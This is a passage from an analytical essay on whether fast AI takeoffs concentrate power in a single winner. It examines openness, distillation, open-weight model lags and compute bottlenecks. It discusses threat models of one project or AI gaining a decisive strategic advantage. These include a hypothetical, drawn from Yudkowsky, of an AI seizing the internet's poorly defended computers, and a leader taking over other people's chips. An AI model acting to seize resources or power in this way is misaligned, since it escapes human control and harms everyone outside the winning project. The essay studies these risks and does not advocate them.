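A two-week takeoff would favour a single winner under any of these leads, and a five-year takeoff would probably leave several powers. The answer for a one-year takeoff depends on whether one counts states or companies. If today's leads lasted, the leading state would be more than halfway through takeoff before its rival started, but several companies inside that state would go through it at almost the same time.

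### When rivals speed up too

It is a big assumption that today's leads would last. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenario was the example of a slow takeoff with one winner, argued in August 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He later found a mistake in his argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

He pictures a soft takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could probably have conquered the world during or after the Industrial Revolution. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best wooden warships of 1850 obsolete within about a decade. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of about four months to three years should be worth as much as 30 years was then. Leads of that length are fairly common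 in technology, so a project that starts takeoff with one and keeps it for a few years would have a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo had reasons to think a leader could keep its lead. It could hoard its discoveries, attract talent and investment, gain data from its growing number of users, and lobby for regulations that hold back competitors. But spies and leaks would help rivals, and a project that refused to sell its innovations would give up money it could have spent on research. He thought spies and leaks had mattered more in the Industrial Revolution, when secrets had decades to get out and spies could steal from whole economies, whereas an AI company would have to keep its secrets for only a few years.

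He confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leading project has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If the rival starts gaining 300 ideas a year, the 90 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 900 ideas.

Kokotajlo compares two projects that hoard all their discoveries to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one car joins three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the first car stays three seconds ahead. Real projects also learn from public research. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from outside, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds becomes much smaller. Keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a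 three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

The same reasoning weakens the direct effect of speed on polarity. Suppose takeoff becomes ten times shorter and every way of catching up, including research, copying, hiring and theft, becomes ten times quicker. A four-month lead in a one-year takeoff becomes a 12-day lead in a 37-day one, which is still a third of the takeoff, so the leader gains nothing. If catching up becomes only three times quicker, the lead is about 40 days, which is longer than the whole takeoff.

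So the direct effect depends on whether catching up speeds up less than progress at the frontier. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested it would, because leaks and spying depend partly on people and institutions, which AI may not speed up as much as technology. Kokotajlo agreed this would help the leader, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He predicted only that a decisive strategic advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

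I think the commenter's point is strongest for extremely short takeoffs. A rival that learns the leader's method still has to train its own system. Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks even with a very efficient algorithm, and by then a two-week takeoff would be over. Stealing the finished model would be much quicker, so the leader would also have to protect its weights. In takeoffs lasting a year or more, rivals have time to benefit from nearly everything that speeds up the leader, so a uniform speed-up is a more reasonable approximation.

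Recent history gives a little support to the idea that leads shrink as progress speeds up. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen more than twice as fast as scores have among models that don't reason. Over roughly the same period, leads have become much shorter than GPT-4's. But two trends can coincide even if neither causes the other and they have no common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, which have both risen for centuries. GPT-4 may also have had a long lead because it was unusually good for its time.

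Time may not be the right way to measure a lead. Another commenter asked Kokotajlo whether the number of extra ideas a leader has might matter more than how long rivals would take to discover them. He replied that it might, and called his own model "a bit janky". If ideas matter more, a leader could become dominant while staying the same amount of time ahead, because its lead in ability would keep growing. That could happen in a slow takeoff too, so the concentration of power would depend less on takeoff speed.

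The size of the competitors also matters. Paul Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo answered that a company might take over its own government through AI-enhanced lobbying and activism, without fighting it. He also guessed that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive strategic advantage. Both therefore thought that a takeoff of several years could leave one power dominant, though under somewhat different conditions.

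### Telling a direct effect from a common cause

A direct effect and a common cause can operate together, and the covariance formula needs one more term to allow for both:

covariance = average covariance within the two groups + p(1 − p) × a × b

One group is the futures with the candidate cause, and the other is the futures without it. The new term measures how much of the link between speed and polarity remains when the candidate is held fixed. It is zero if the candidate explains the whole link.

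In a simple version of Byrnes's argument, again with invented numbers, half of all futures have a paradigm change, which raises the chance of a fast takeoff from 20% to 80%. The chance of one dominant project is 70% if takeoff is fast and 30% if it is slow, and the paradigm affects that chance only through takeoff speed. The correlation (phi) between fast takeoff and a dominant project is then 0.40. Their covariance is 0.100, of which 0.064 remains within the groups with and without a paradigm change, so holding the paradigm fixed removes only about a third of it.

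Suppose a paradigm change also makes training cheap, so that many others can build the same system, and that this lowers the chance of one dominant project by 24 percentage points at any given speed. This exactly cancels the leader's advantage from the faster takeoff, so a paradigm change has no overall effect on polarity. Phi is still 0.26, and all of that correlation comes from speed.

If a paradigm change concentrates power only by making takeoff fast, which then removes the leader's rivals, it is the first step in a causal chain rather than a common cause in Reichenbach's sense. It would be a common cause if it also helped the leader in a way that didn't depend on speed, for instance because only one project understood the new method and could keep it secret for years. Byrnes expects researchers to publish most of what they find, so the paradigm change he describes would give the leader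 little advantage apart from speed.

One can distinguish the two cases by fixing speed instead of the candidate. On nights when the leading man is healthy, bad food still makes the leading lady more likely to be ill, because the food reaches her by a separate route. In the simple version of Byrnes's argument, a paradigm change makes no difference to polarity among takeoffs of equal length. This leads to four questions to ask about any candidate:

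1. Could it turn out either way, and would this be settled before the takeoff is over?
2. Does it make a fast takeoff more likely or less likely, and by how much?
3. Among takeoffs of the same length, does it change how many powers remain?
4. Once it is fixed, how much of the correlation between speed and polarity is left?

A candidate that speeds up takeoff but fails the third question might still be an important cause of both outcomes, though only through the direct effect of speed. This matters to anyone hoping to influence polarity, because if speed acts directly, slowing takeoff by any means should leave more powers at the end. If the correlation comes entirely from a common cause, slowing takeoff by some unrelated means would not change polarity.

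Any correlation left in the fourth question doesn't prove a direct effect. Speed and polarity might have two common causes, and fixing one would leave the correlation due to the other. Turning a matter of degree into a yes-or-no variable can also leave some correlation. If "many chips" covers everything from twice today's supply to a thousand times, futures in that group still differ greatly in chip supply, which could affect both speed and polarity. Openness, hardware supply, state involvement and compute governance all come in degrees, so fixing a two-value version of any of them probably won't remove the whole correlation.

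Another mistake is to look only at takeoffs that end in catastrophe. As the example of 100 invented takeoffs showed, this can create a correlation between unrelated variables. Selecting cases by anything else that both speed and polarity affect can do the same, and a story's fame may be an example. If people mainly remember stories in which takeoff is sudden or many AIs compete, most of the slow takeoffs they remember will be multipolar, even if speed and polarity are unrelated across all stories.

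The opposite error is to dismiss a real cause because a later step seems to explain everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that holding an intermediate step in a chain fixed makes the events on either side of it statistically independent, as holding a common cause fixed would. Probabilities alone can't distinguish the two cases, so one needs to know what came first. Lead time is the most likely source of this confusion. If state funding put one project two years ahead and that lead left it without rivals, a comparison restricted to futures with equal leads would show funding making no difference, but the lead wouldn't be a competing explanation because the funding produced it.

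## Openness of AI research

Openness affects polarity because developers who can read a leader's papers, reuse its code or download its models find it easier to keep up. But to explain why fast takeoffs tend to have one winner, secrecy would have to speed up takeoff as well as make it harder for rivals to keep up.

### Papers, code, weights and leaks

Some kinds of sharing help rivals much more than others. Open science means publishing methods and results. Krakovna (2016) points out in *Clopen AI* that rivals can find it hard to rebuild a system from a paper, because neural networks depend on settings that take a lot of tuning. Open code removes much of that difficulty, and open weights let a rival skip training and run the finished model. But someone who has only the weights may not know how to train a better model. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just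 4 months behind*, Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 report, and none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Knowledge also leaks when employees change jobs, when thieves copy code or weights, and when developers distil rivals' models by training their own models on the outputs. A company that publishes nothing can still help its rivals catch up through distillation if it sells access to its model.

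### How sharing affects pace and competition

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers what would happen if developers shared more of their code, algorithms and ideas. More people could use existing methods, and researchers at different companies would duplicate less of each other's work. But sharing could also weaken the incentive to invest in research, since companies invest partly to profit from ideas their competitors don't have. Some incentives would remain even under full openness, because copying takes time, which gives the inventor a head start, and companies that let researchers publish find it easier to hire good ones.

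Bostrom concludes that a developer probably speeds up progress a little by choosing to share more. A law or social norm that made everyone share could speed it up or slow it down. Even voluntary sharing could slow progress, and he cites an economic model in which a philanthropist's free inventions drive out so much commercial research that growth falls. He expects a marginal increase in openness to affect speed modestly at most.

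Developers who publish a model's weights risk losing profits, because any cloud provider can then sell access to the model, which pushes prices down. In July 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (small chunks of text) for one of its models, while another company sold the same model for $0.18, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, providers of closed models took 96% of the revenue from models between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

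Bostrom writes about the pace of AI development in general, not the length of a takeoff. If sharing speeds up research only before AI reaches human level, takeoff starts earlier but isn't necessarily shorter. Sharing would shorten takeoff only if developers kept doing it during the takeoff, when they have the most to lose.

The effect on competition is clearer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them should be near the frontier. Bostrom worries that the leader would then be unable to pause. If an otherwise finished system needs six more months of safety work, a leader that is only two months ahead can't do that work without losing its lead.

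He expects openness to make it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of advanced AI, and less likely that a singleton forms. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. It could be a democratic world government, so it doesn't have to serve a small group.

### Who gains from shared ideas

Openness also affects what kind of actor wins, and Bostrom thinks this depends on whether hardware or software is the bottleneck. When research is closed, any company or small group might happen to make the crucial discovery. If everyone shares their algorithms and compute is scarce, power goes to whoever has the most compute, which will mostly be governments and those who are already rich.

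If compute is plentiful and the missing ingredient is an idea, openness helps small groups instead. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which an AI requires *k* key ideas and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, one person working alone has each idea with probability *p*, and a team of *n* people has it with probability *q*:

p = 1 − e^(−ry)

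q = 1 − e^(−rny)

If a person working alone has a chance *p* of finding each missing idea and a team has a chance *q*, their chances of finding all *k* ideas are pᵏ and qᵏ. For example, if *p* is 10%, a team of ten has a 65% chance of finding each idea. The team is then about 6.5 times as likely to succeed as the person working alone when one idea is missing, and about 11,700 times as likely when five are missing. Large teams nearly always win in a closed field, because everyone has to find all five ideas themselves. In an open field, the first four become public and anyone might add the fifth.

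Bostrom concludes that if there is a hardware overhang and one final idea sets off an intelligence explosion, openness makes it more likely that a small group gains control of the future. This is his paper's best example of openness leading to a fast, unipolar takeoff. However, openness here mainly affects how large the winning group is. Its rivals already have four of the five ideas needed, so a single power emerges only if takeoff ends before they can find or copy the last one.

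### Whether improvements stay with one project

Sharing has little effect on polarity if one project can improve its AI faster than the rest of the world combined. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a project could do this in a 2008 online debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that asks for investment in a set of tools for making better tools. It plans to keep its main improvements secret until it is productive enough to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He compares it with a team led by Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968, the team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed.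 Hanson thinks most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and a secret project can't draw on that community as easily.

Hanson also lists factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. Information leaks and shared standards narrow the gap, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices widens it. He thinks the gains from farming and industry were less unequal than those from the origin of life, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then. Yudkowsky agrees that all these factors matter and adds others, including how quickly a competitor's output improves its own abilities and whether it can keep others from using what it has. Many people can use the same design, but an AI that seizes the internet's poorly defended computers can then defend them against other AIs.

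Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay local mainly because AIs with different designs would store what they learnt in incompatible forms. Two AIs that saw the same apple would each form their own concept of it, and neither could simply copy the other's. In 2008, programmers couldn't buy learnt knowledge and plug it into a new AI, so they usually had it learn everything again from examples. He expected improvements to an AI's own code to be just as hard to trade. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms and then converge on a few standards. He also thought human-level AI would need so much learnt content that groups sharing it would beat people who started from scratch.

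So far, language models have turned out more like Hanson expected. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes a Stanford analysis of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In September 2025, 63% of the new fine-tuned models on the site (existing models that someone has trained further) used a Chinese base model. Their developers are reusing what another model has already learnt, which Yudkowsky thought was hard. Distillation also avoids his incompatibility problem, because language models mostly output text, which any other language model can learn from.

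This doesn't settle what would happen during a takeoff. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with AI that rewrites its own code, and a new paradigm might make systems incompatible again. Even if Hanson is right that designs eventually converge, standards may take years to form, and a fast takeoff lasts months at most.

### The wrong sign for a common cause

If openness speeds up takeoff and spreads power, it tends to pair fast takeoffs with several winners and slow ones with a single winner, the reverse of the usual pairing. With half of all futures open and the same even splits as before, the covariance formula gives a phi equal to the effect on speed multiplied by the effect on polarity. If openness makes a fast takeoff 10 percentage points more likely and a unipolar outcome 40 points less likely, phi is 0.1 × −0.4, or −0.04. Openness would then slightly weaken the overall correlation instead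 of explaining it, so the correlation would be slightly stronger among futures with the same degree of openness.

Forced sharing could have the opposite effect on speed. If a law required developers to publish everything, and the lost profits made a fast takeoff 10 points less likely, phi would be +0.04, which has the right sign but is tiny. For phi to reach 0.30, as in the seven takeover stories, a law that made unipolar outcomes 50 points less likely would also have to cut the chance of a fast takeoff from 80% to 20%. That drop is far larger than the modest influence Bostrom expects openness to have.

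Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that banning closed-source AI would make takeoff even shorter and still leave one AI dominant. He also doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, because a small group with a few chips could build the system in secret. He expects takeoff to become much sharper if knowledge of how the new kind of AI works spreads. He thinks the only way to slow takeoff deliberately would be for one group or consortium to have a long lead, keep its algorithms secret, and use up the lead on testing and safety work, and that this might gain months at best.

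If Byrnes is right, openness affects speed but has little effect on polarity, so it explains none of the correlation. His one route to a slower takeoff depends on secrecy and a clear leader, while the slow, multipolar stories have the opposite conditions. But his claim about polarity is more doubtful than his claim about speed. If everyone had to publish their code immediately, rivals could be only days behind, and several might finish training before the first superintelligence had secured its position. A ban that worked could then lead to a fast takeoff with several winners, as in the Flash Economy story, which also depends on someone sharing the breakthrough.

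### Secrecy that makes progress look sudden

Secrecy is a better candidate if it can both give one project a long lead and make takeoff fast. It can certainly make takeoff *look* fast. Suppose a project needs 18 months to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, and nobody outside finds out until the last month. Takeoff would seem to outsiders to last a month, but it would still be slow when measured by its actual duration.

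Secrecy could make takeoff speed and unipolarity appear correlated when they aren't. Suppose half of all leading projects are secret, and half of all takeoffs are fast whether or not the project is secret. Secrecy makes some slow takeoffs look fast, raising the share that appear fast from 50% to 80%. It also raises the chance of a single winner from 20% to 60%. The phi between apparent speed and unipolarity is then about 0.13, although the phi for real speed is zero. Historians who relied on public announcements would conclude that fast takeoffs concentrate power.

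The surprise would still matter, because rivals can't react to progress they haven't heard about. If they knew, they might increase their own spending, try to steal the method, or ask a government to step in. Krakovna distinguishes technical information, such as code, from strategic information, such as goals and timelines. A leader can increase its advantage by hiding either kind, but hiding its timeline does this by giving rivals less warning. In terms of the four earlier questions, secrecy clearly affects how many powers remain among takeoffs of the same length, but it doesn't affect real speed.

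Secrecy might speed up takeoff by raising profits. A company that keeps its methods secret can charge more, attract more investment, and spend the money on compute and researchers, which would make takeoff faster and leave rivals further behind. The high revenues of closed companies give this idea some support. But profits take time to turn into chips and research, so they could do more to shorten a takeoff of several years than one of a few weeks. A secret project also loses much of the outside help that Hanson considers essential.

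A company that wants to win a race has little reason to save up good methods and use them all at once, so hoarding probably doesn't explain both a fast takeoff and concentrated power. If the hoarded methods leaked, competitors would improve suddenly, but this would reduce the leader's advantage.

### How far behind open models are

The best available measure of how quickly knowledge spreads is the lag between closed models and models with public weights. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson calculated for Epoch AI that the lag was four months, or eight points on Epoch AI's index. An earlier estimate was three months and about seven points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change as a slight widening since October 2025.

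Other measures suggest that the gap is shrinking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed similarly to closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, it had put the gap at six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The low end of the new range matches Epoch AI's average, so the two organisations disagree more about the trend than about the present gap.

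Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, using data from the research nonprofit METR on the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. It also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in not much more than a year. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and short trends like these are easy to overinterpret.

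All these figures depend on how "behind" is defined. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each open model with the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60 by then. Epoch AI's numbers have the same complication. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, a gap of eight points represents about seven months of progress, not four. For polarity, the time a rival will need to reach the leader's present level matters more than the time since the leader was at the rival's present level.

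Open models may also be further behind than public benchmarks show. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's average, the lag would be nearly eight months. Part of the difference may arise because people who run private benchmarks sometimes access open models through outside providers that make them perform worse.

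People who have a model's weights can't always run it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for running it needs at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's report describes such a model as open but not runnable by most people who hold it. Open weights for models this large mostly help organisations that already have a lot of compute. The best open model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below.

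### Models that nobody outside has seen

Counting unreleased models, the real gap between leader and follower is the public lag plus the time the leader holds back its finished model, minus the time the follower holds back its own. If the public lag is four months, the leader waits three months and the follower waits one, the real gap is six months. If both wait equally long, the real gap equals the public lag.

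Delays in releasing weights can also make a developer look further behind than it is. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights later that month, according to Hindustan Times, so measuring from the weights' release would overstate how far behind Moonshot AI was. An analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised by @IT in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, found that the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has generally grown. Longer lags in public weights could therefore reflect slower releases instead of less capable developers.

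The leaders' private models are plausibly further ahead than their public ones, especially if the leaders hold a model back for safety tests or use it for their own research. But even if the gap really were eight months, it would show only that the leader has longer before others catch up, not that secrecy makes takeoff faster.

### Distillation and the retreat from openness

If rivals keep up mainly by distilling the leaders' models, the leaders can increase their lead without publishing less. They can limit who has access, block suspicious accounts, or hide the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and that hidden reasoning may be causing trouble for DeepSeek. According to the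 article, Chinese models lag by three to six months, and tighter restrictions could increase that to about nine. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

This test doesn't isolate the effect of openness, because the United States also tightened rules on renting advanced chips in Asia around the same time. Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, reportedly delayed releases because it couldn't get enough advanced chips. A wider gap could therefore come from less distillation, less compute or both.

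The nine-month figure is also a projection. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports the engineer Sebastian Raschka's finding that, as of early December 2026, open models had mostly been two to six months behind closed ones on release. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that had come out only 64 days earlier. Raschka's figures don't show a steady trend. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Each lag is the age of the closed model that the open one matched, so an open model with a short lag can still be far behind the newest closed model.

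Distillation would probably matter less in a very short takeoff. Rivals can learn from a model's outputs only if they can get them, and Byrnes doesn't expect developers to deploy the decisive system before it becomes superintelligent. Even in a slower takeoff, distillation helps rivals catch up with the leader more than overtake it, because the leader has to build the better model first.

Some developers are sharing less. Meta released its Llama models openly, but its later Muse Spark is closed, and Moonshot AI made its licence stricter between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, as @IT reports. RedMonk also found that delays in releasing weights were increasingly explained by commercial reasons rather than safety reviews. Still, 51% of the 96 models it tracks are open in some form. This evidence concerns weights, and a company can publish its weights while saying less about its research, or do the reverse.

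Other developers have become more open because they faced strong competition. The Decoder reported that Baidu's chief executive used to favour closed models, but that the company released its Ernie 4.5 weights in June 2025 under pressure from successful open rivals. Stanford's researchers listed more than a dozen Chinese organisations publishing high-performing models. This fits the idea that openness helps many developers stay near the frontier, but competition also leads developers to open their models. A company with a long lead has less need to attract users by giving its models away, so if secrecy and long leads go together, the lead may have caused the secrecy.

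### Evidence that would support openness

The case for openness as a common cause would be stronger if leading companies became more secretive and then progressed faster than similar companies that kept sharing their research. Progress would have to be measured with dated tests of internal models, because a public release can look like a sudden advance when the company had only hidden its earlier progress. The secretive companies' leads would also have to grow by more than their faster progress could explain. Ideally, both groups would have had similar access to chips and similar leads beforehand, so that neither factor could account for the change. If secrecy lengthened a company's lead without changing its real rate of progress, it would be a cause of concentrated power but wouldn't explain why concentration goes with speed.

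## Supply of computing hardware

A company that has copied everything its rivals know can still fall behind for lack of chips. A larger total supply of compute could make takeoff faster, and a large share of that supply could leave one project without serious rivals. Total supply and share are different variables, because supply could grow tenfold without changing any company's share, and one company could buy its rivals' chips without adding to the total.

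### Amount and distribution

If more compute makes takeoff faster, and unequal holdings make a single winner more likely, there are four possibilities:

| | Many developers hold it | A few developers hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful compute | Fast, multipolar | Fast, unipolar |
| Scarce compute | Slow, multipolar | Slow, unipolar |

Hardware supply predicts a fast takeoff with one winner only if compute is plentiful and a few developers hold most of it. If many developers share plentiful compute, takeoff is fast but leaves several powers, and if a few developers hold most of a scarce supply, power is concentrated but takeoff is slow. Hardware would therefore explain why fast takeoff is usually paired with concentrated power, and slow takeoff with distributed power, only if compute tended to be divided unequally when it was plentiful and more equally when it was scarce.

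There may also be no single winner even if only a few actors control most of the world's compute. If five companies each had a fifth of the world's compute, small developers couldn't compete, but the five would still be evenly matched.

The amount of compute can also affect polarity, because compute is plentiful only relative to what a takeoff requires. Suppose the world has four times the compute a project needs to build and run the decisive system. Only a project with at least a quarter of the total can then take part, whereas 1% is enough if the world has a hundred times the requirement. The maximum number of contenders rises from four to a hundred, even if nobody's share changes. A larger supply therefore pushes towards a faster takeoff with more competitors, much as training that needs little compute does in Byrnes's scenario.

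### Unused compute

An overhang could shorten takeoff without any new chips. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines the size of an overhang as how far leading developers could quickly scale up their training runs if they wanted to and were allowed to. Compute in the largest runs has been growing about 4.5-fold a year. If developers stopped scaling up for two years while chip production carried on as before, they could then start a run 20 times as large as their last one, making two years of growth in the time it takes to train one model.

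That assumes progress can catch up with where it would have been. It might instead resume at its old rate, leaving everyone two years behind. AI Impacts expects an outcome somewhere in between, and suggests asking how good a model the size of GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute was almost all that developers lacked, and catching up should be easy. But developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and each generation of AI brings in revenue, data and researchers for the next. Developers would lose those benefits during a halt.

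There is little historical evidence that a technology catches up after its progress is interrupted. In December 2023, AI Impacts published Jeffrey Heninger's search for technologies that had stopped improving for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, and then improved unusually fast because an important input had got better in the meantime. He looked at several hundred graphs and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which rose little between 1939 and 1963, when a car first broke it using a jet engine, a technology engineers had since developed for aircraft. The record then rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to its old trend, and stalled again.

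Heninger suggested that governments rarely lift a ban completely, that investors and researchers move to other fields, and that the makers of the input lose customers. A reader replied on the AI Impacts blog that AI might be different. Most technologies advance only as fast as research into them, but the bottleneck for AI might be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a halt.

Chip progress depends partly on AI spending. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, got about half of its data-centre revenue from its four or five largest customers between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI. If those customers stopped building larger AI systems, Nvidia would have less money and less reason to improve its chips.

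Heninger's search also covers only overhangs that build up during a halt. Another kind appears whenever a developer finishes training a model. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but that the finished model could run on about eight. On those numbers, the training cluster could run about 1,250 copies. If the model were a capable AI researcher, its developer would gain the equivalent of a large research staff on the day training ended.

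Chips that other people are using are another potential overhang. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Renting, buying or seizing the rest would have given it roughly seven to ten times as much. A new algorithm that needed very little compute, like the one Byrnes expects, would turn almost every existing chip into overhang.

All of these could make takeoff faster, but they affect polarity differently. If a halt ends for everyone on the same day, several developers can scale up together, and the leader will have lost its lead during the halt. When a training cluster suddenly switches to running copies of the model as researchers, whoever trained the model benefits, though someone who stole the model could also run a copy on eight chips. Taking over other people's chips is the clearest route to a fast, unipolar takeoff, because it increases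 the leader's compute and reduces everyone else's.

### More researchers, the same chips

Without new chips, a takeoff could still slow down if AI researchers had more ideas than they could test. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this with a standard formula from economics:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- *Y* is the pace of progress in AI software.
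- *K* is the compute available for research.
- *L* is the amount of research labour, whether humans or AI systems do it.
- *α* is the weight on compute relative to labour, between 0 and 1.
- *ρ* is how easily labour and compute can replace each other.

If *ρ* is 1, compute and researchers are perfect substitutes. If *ρ* is below 0, they are complements, and with compute fixed, adding researchers cannot raise the pace of progress above a certain maximum.

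Let *Y*, *K* and *L* all equal 1 today, and let *α* be 0.5. AI then increases research labour 1,000-fold while compute stays the same. If *ρ* is −1:

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × 1,000⁻¹]⁻¹ = 1 ÷ 0.5005 = 2.0

If *ρ* is −0.2, 1,000^(−0.2) is 0.251, so:

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.251]⁻⁵ = 0.626⁻⁵ ≈ 10.4

The difference is large enough to change what kind of takeoff we should expect. Suppose going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take five years of research at today's pace. Doubling the pace cuts this to two and a half years, which is still slow. A tenfold increase cuts it to about six months, which is fast. (This ignores the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.)

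The next table adds two more values of *ρ* and shows what happens if compute grows tenfold as well.

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum pace with unlimited labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour and 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 | 20 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 39 |
| −0.2 | 10.4 | 32 | 60 |
| 0 | 32 | No maximum | 100 |

The last column also shows how much an advantage in chips speeds up progress. If two projects have the same number of AI researchers and one has ten times the compute, it progresses about ten times as fast as the other when *ρ* is −1, but only about three times as fast when *ρ* is 0. The more severe the compute bottleneck, therefore, the slower the takeoff and the greater the advantage of whoever has the most chips. This works against the usual pairing of fast takeoff with concentrated power, although a fast takeoff could still favour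 the leader by leaving rivals less time to catch up.

### How severe the bottleneck is

Economic estimates of *ρ* range from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought, and one estimate for American manufacturing is −0.4. At −0.4, progress would be less than six times as fast as it is today, even with unlimited AI labour.

The research note gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI. Economists usually estimate *ρ* from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, which is weak evidence about a thousandfold change. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And excellent researchers with limited compute could run smaller experiments, choose them better and stop unpromising ones early, which has no close equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

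Forethought argues that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The world can run far fewer of these than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed down. Forethought offers this as a reply to a possible objection that the number of such experiments is what matters, and that cleverness doesn't much reduce the compute they need. It concludes that *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10–40% chance that software progress alone could be worth at least 100,000 times more training compute in under a year.

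In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the compute bottleneck in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, that suggests the two can easily replace each other. Whitfill and Wu expressed this as an elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

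When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, which means *ρ* is about 0.61. In the example above, a thousandfold increase in labour would then make progress about 330 times as fast. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, a thousandfold increase in labour would not speed up progress. The same 27 observations can therefore support either an extremely fast takeoff or no acceleration, depending on what one counts.

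The result for frontier-sized experiments is especially fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier-sized experiments, and that the estimate could be badly wrong if the number has changed.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call those findings inconclusive and approach the problem from another direction. They ask how much a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to increase research effort for AI progress to keep accelerating without more compute or more people. Their condition multiplies three terms:

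return to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last term at 6.5, based on how scores on the index rise with training compute. Each point on the index must therefore increase research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

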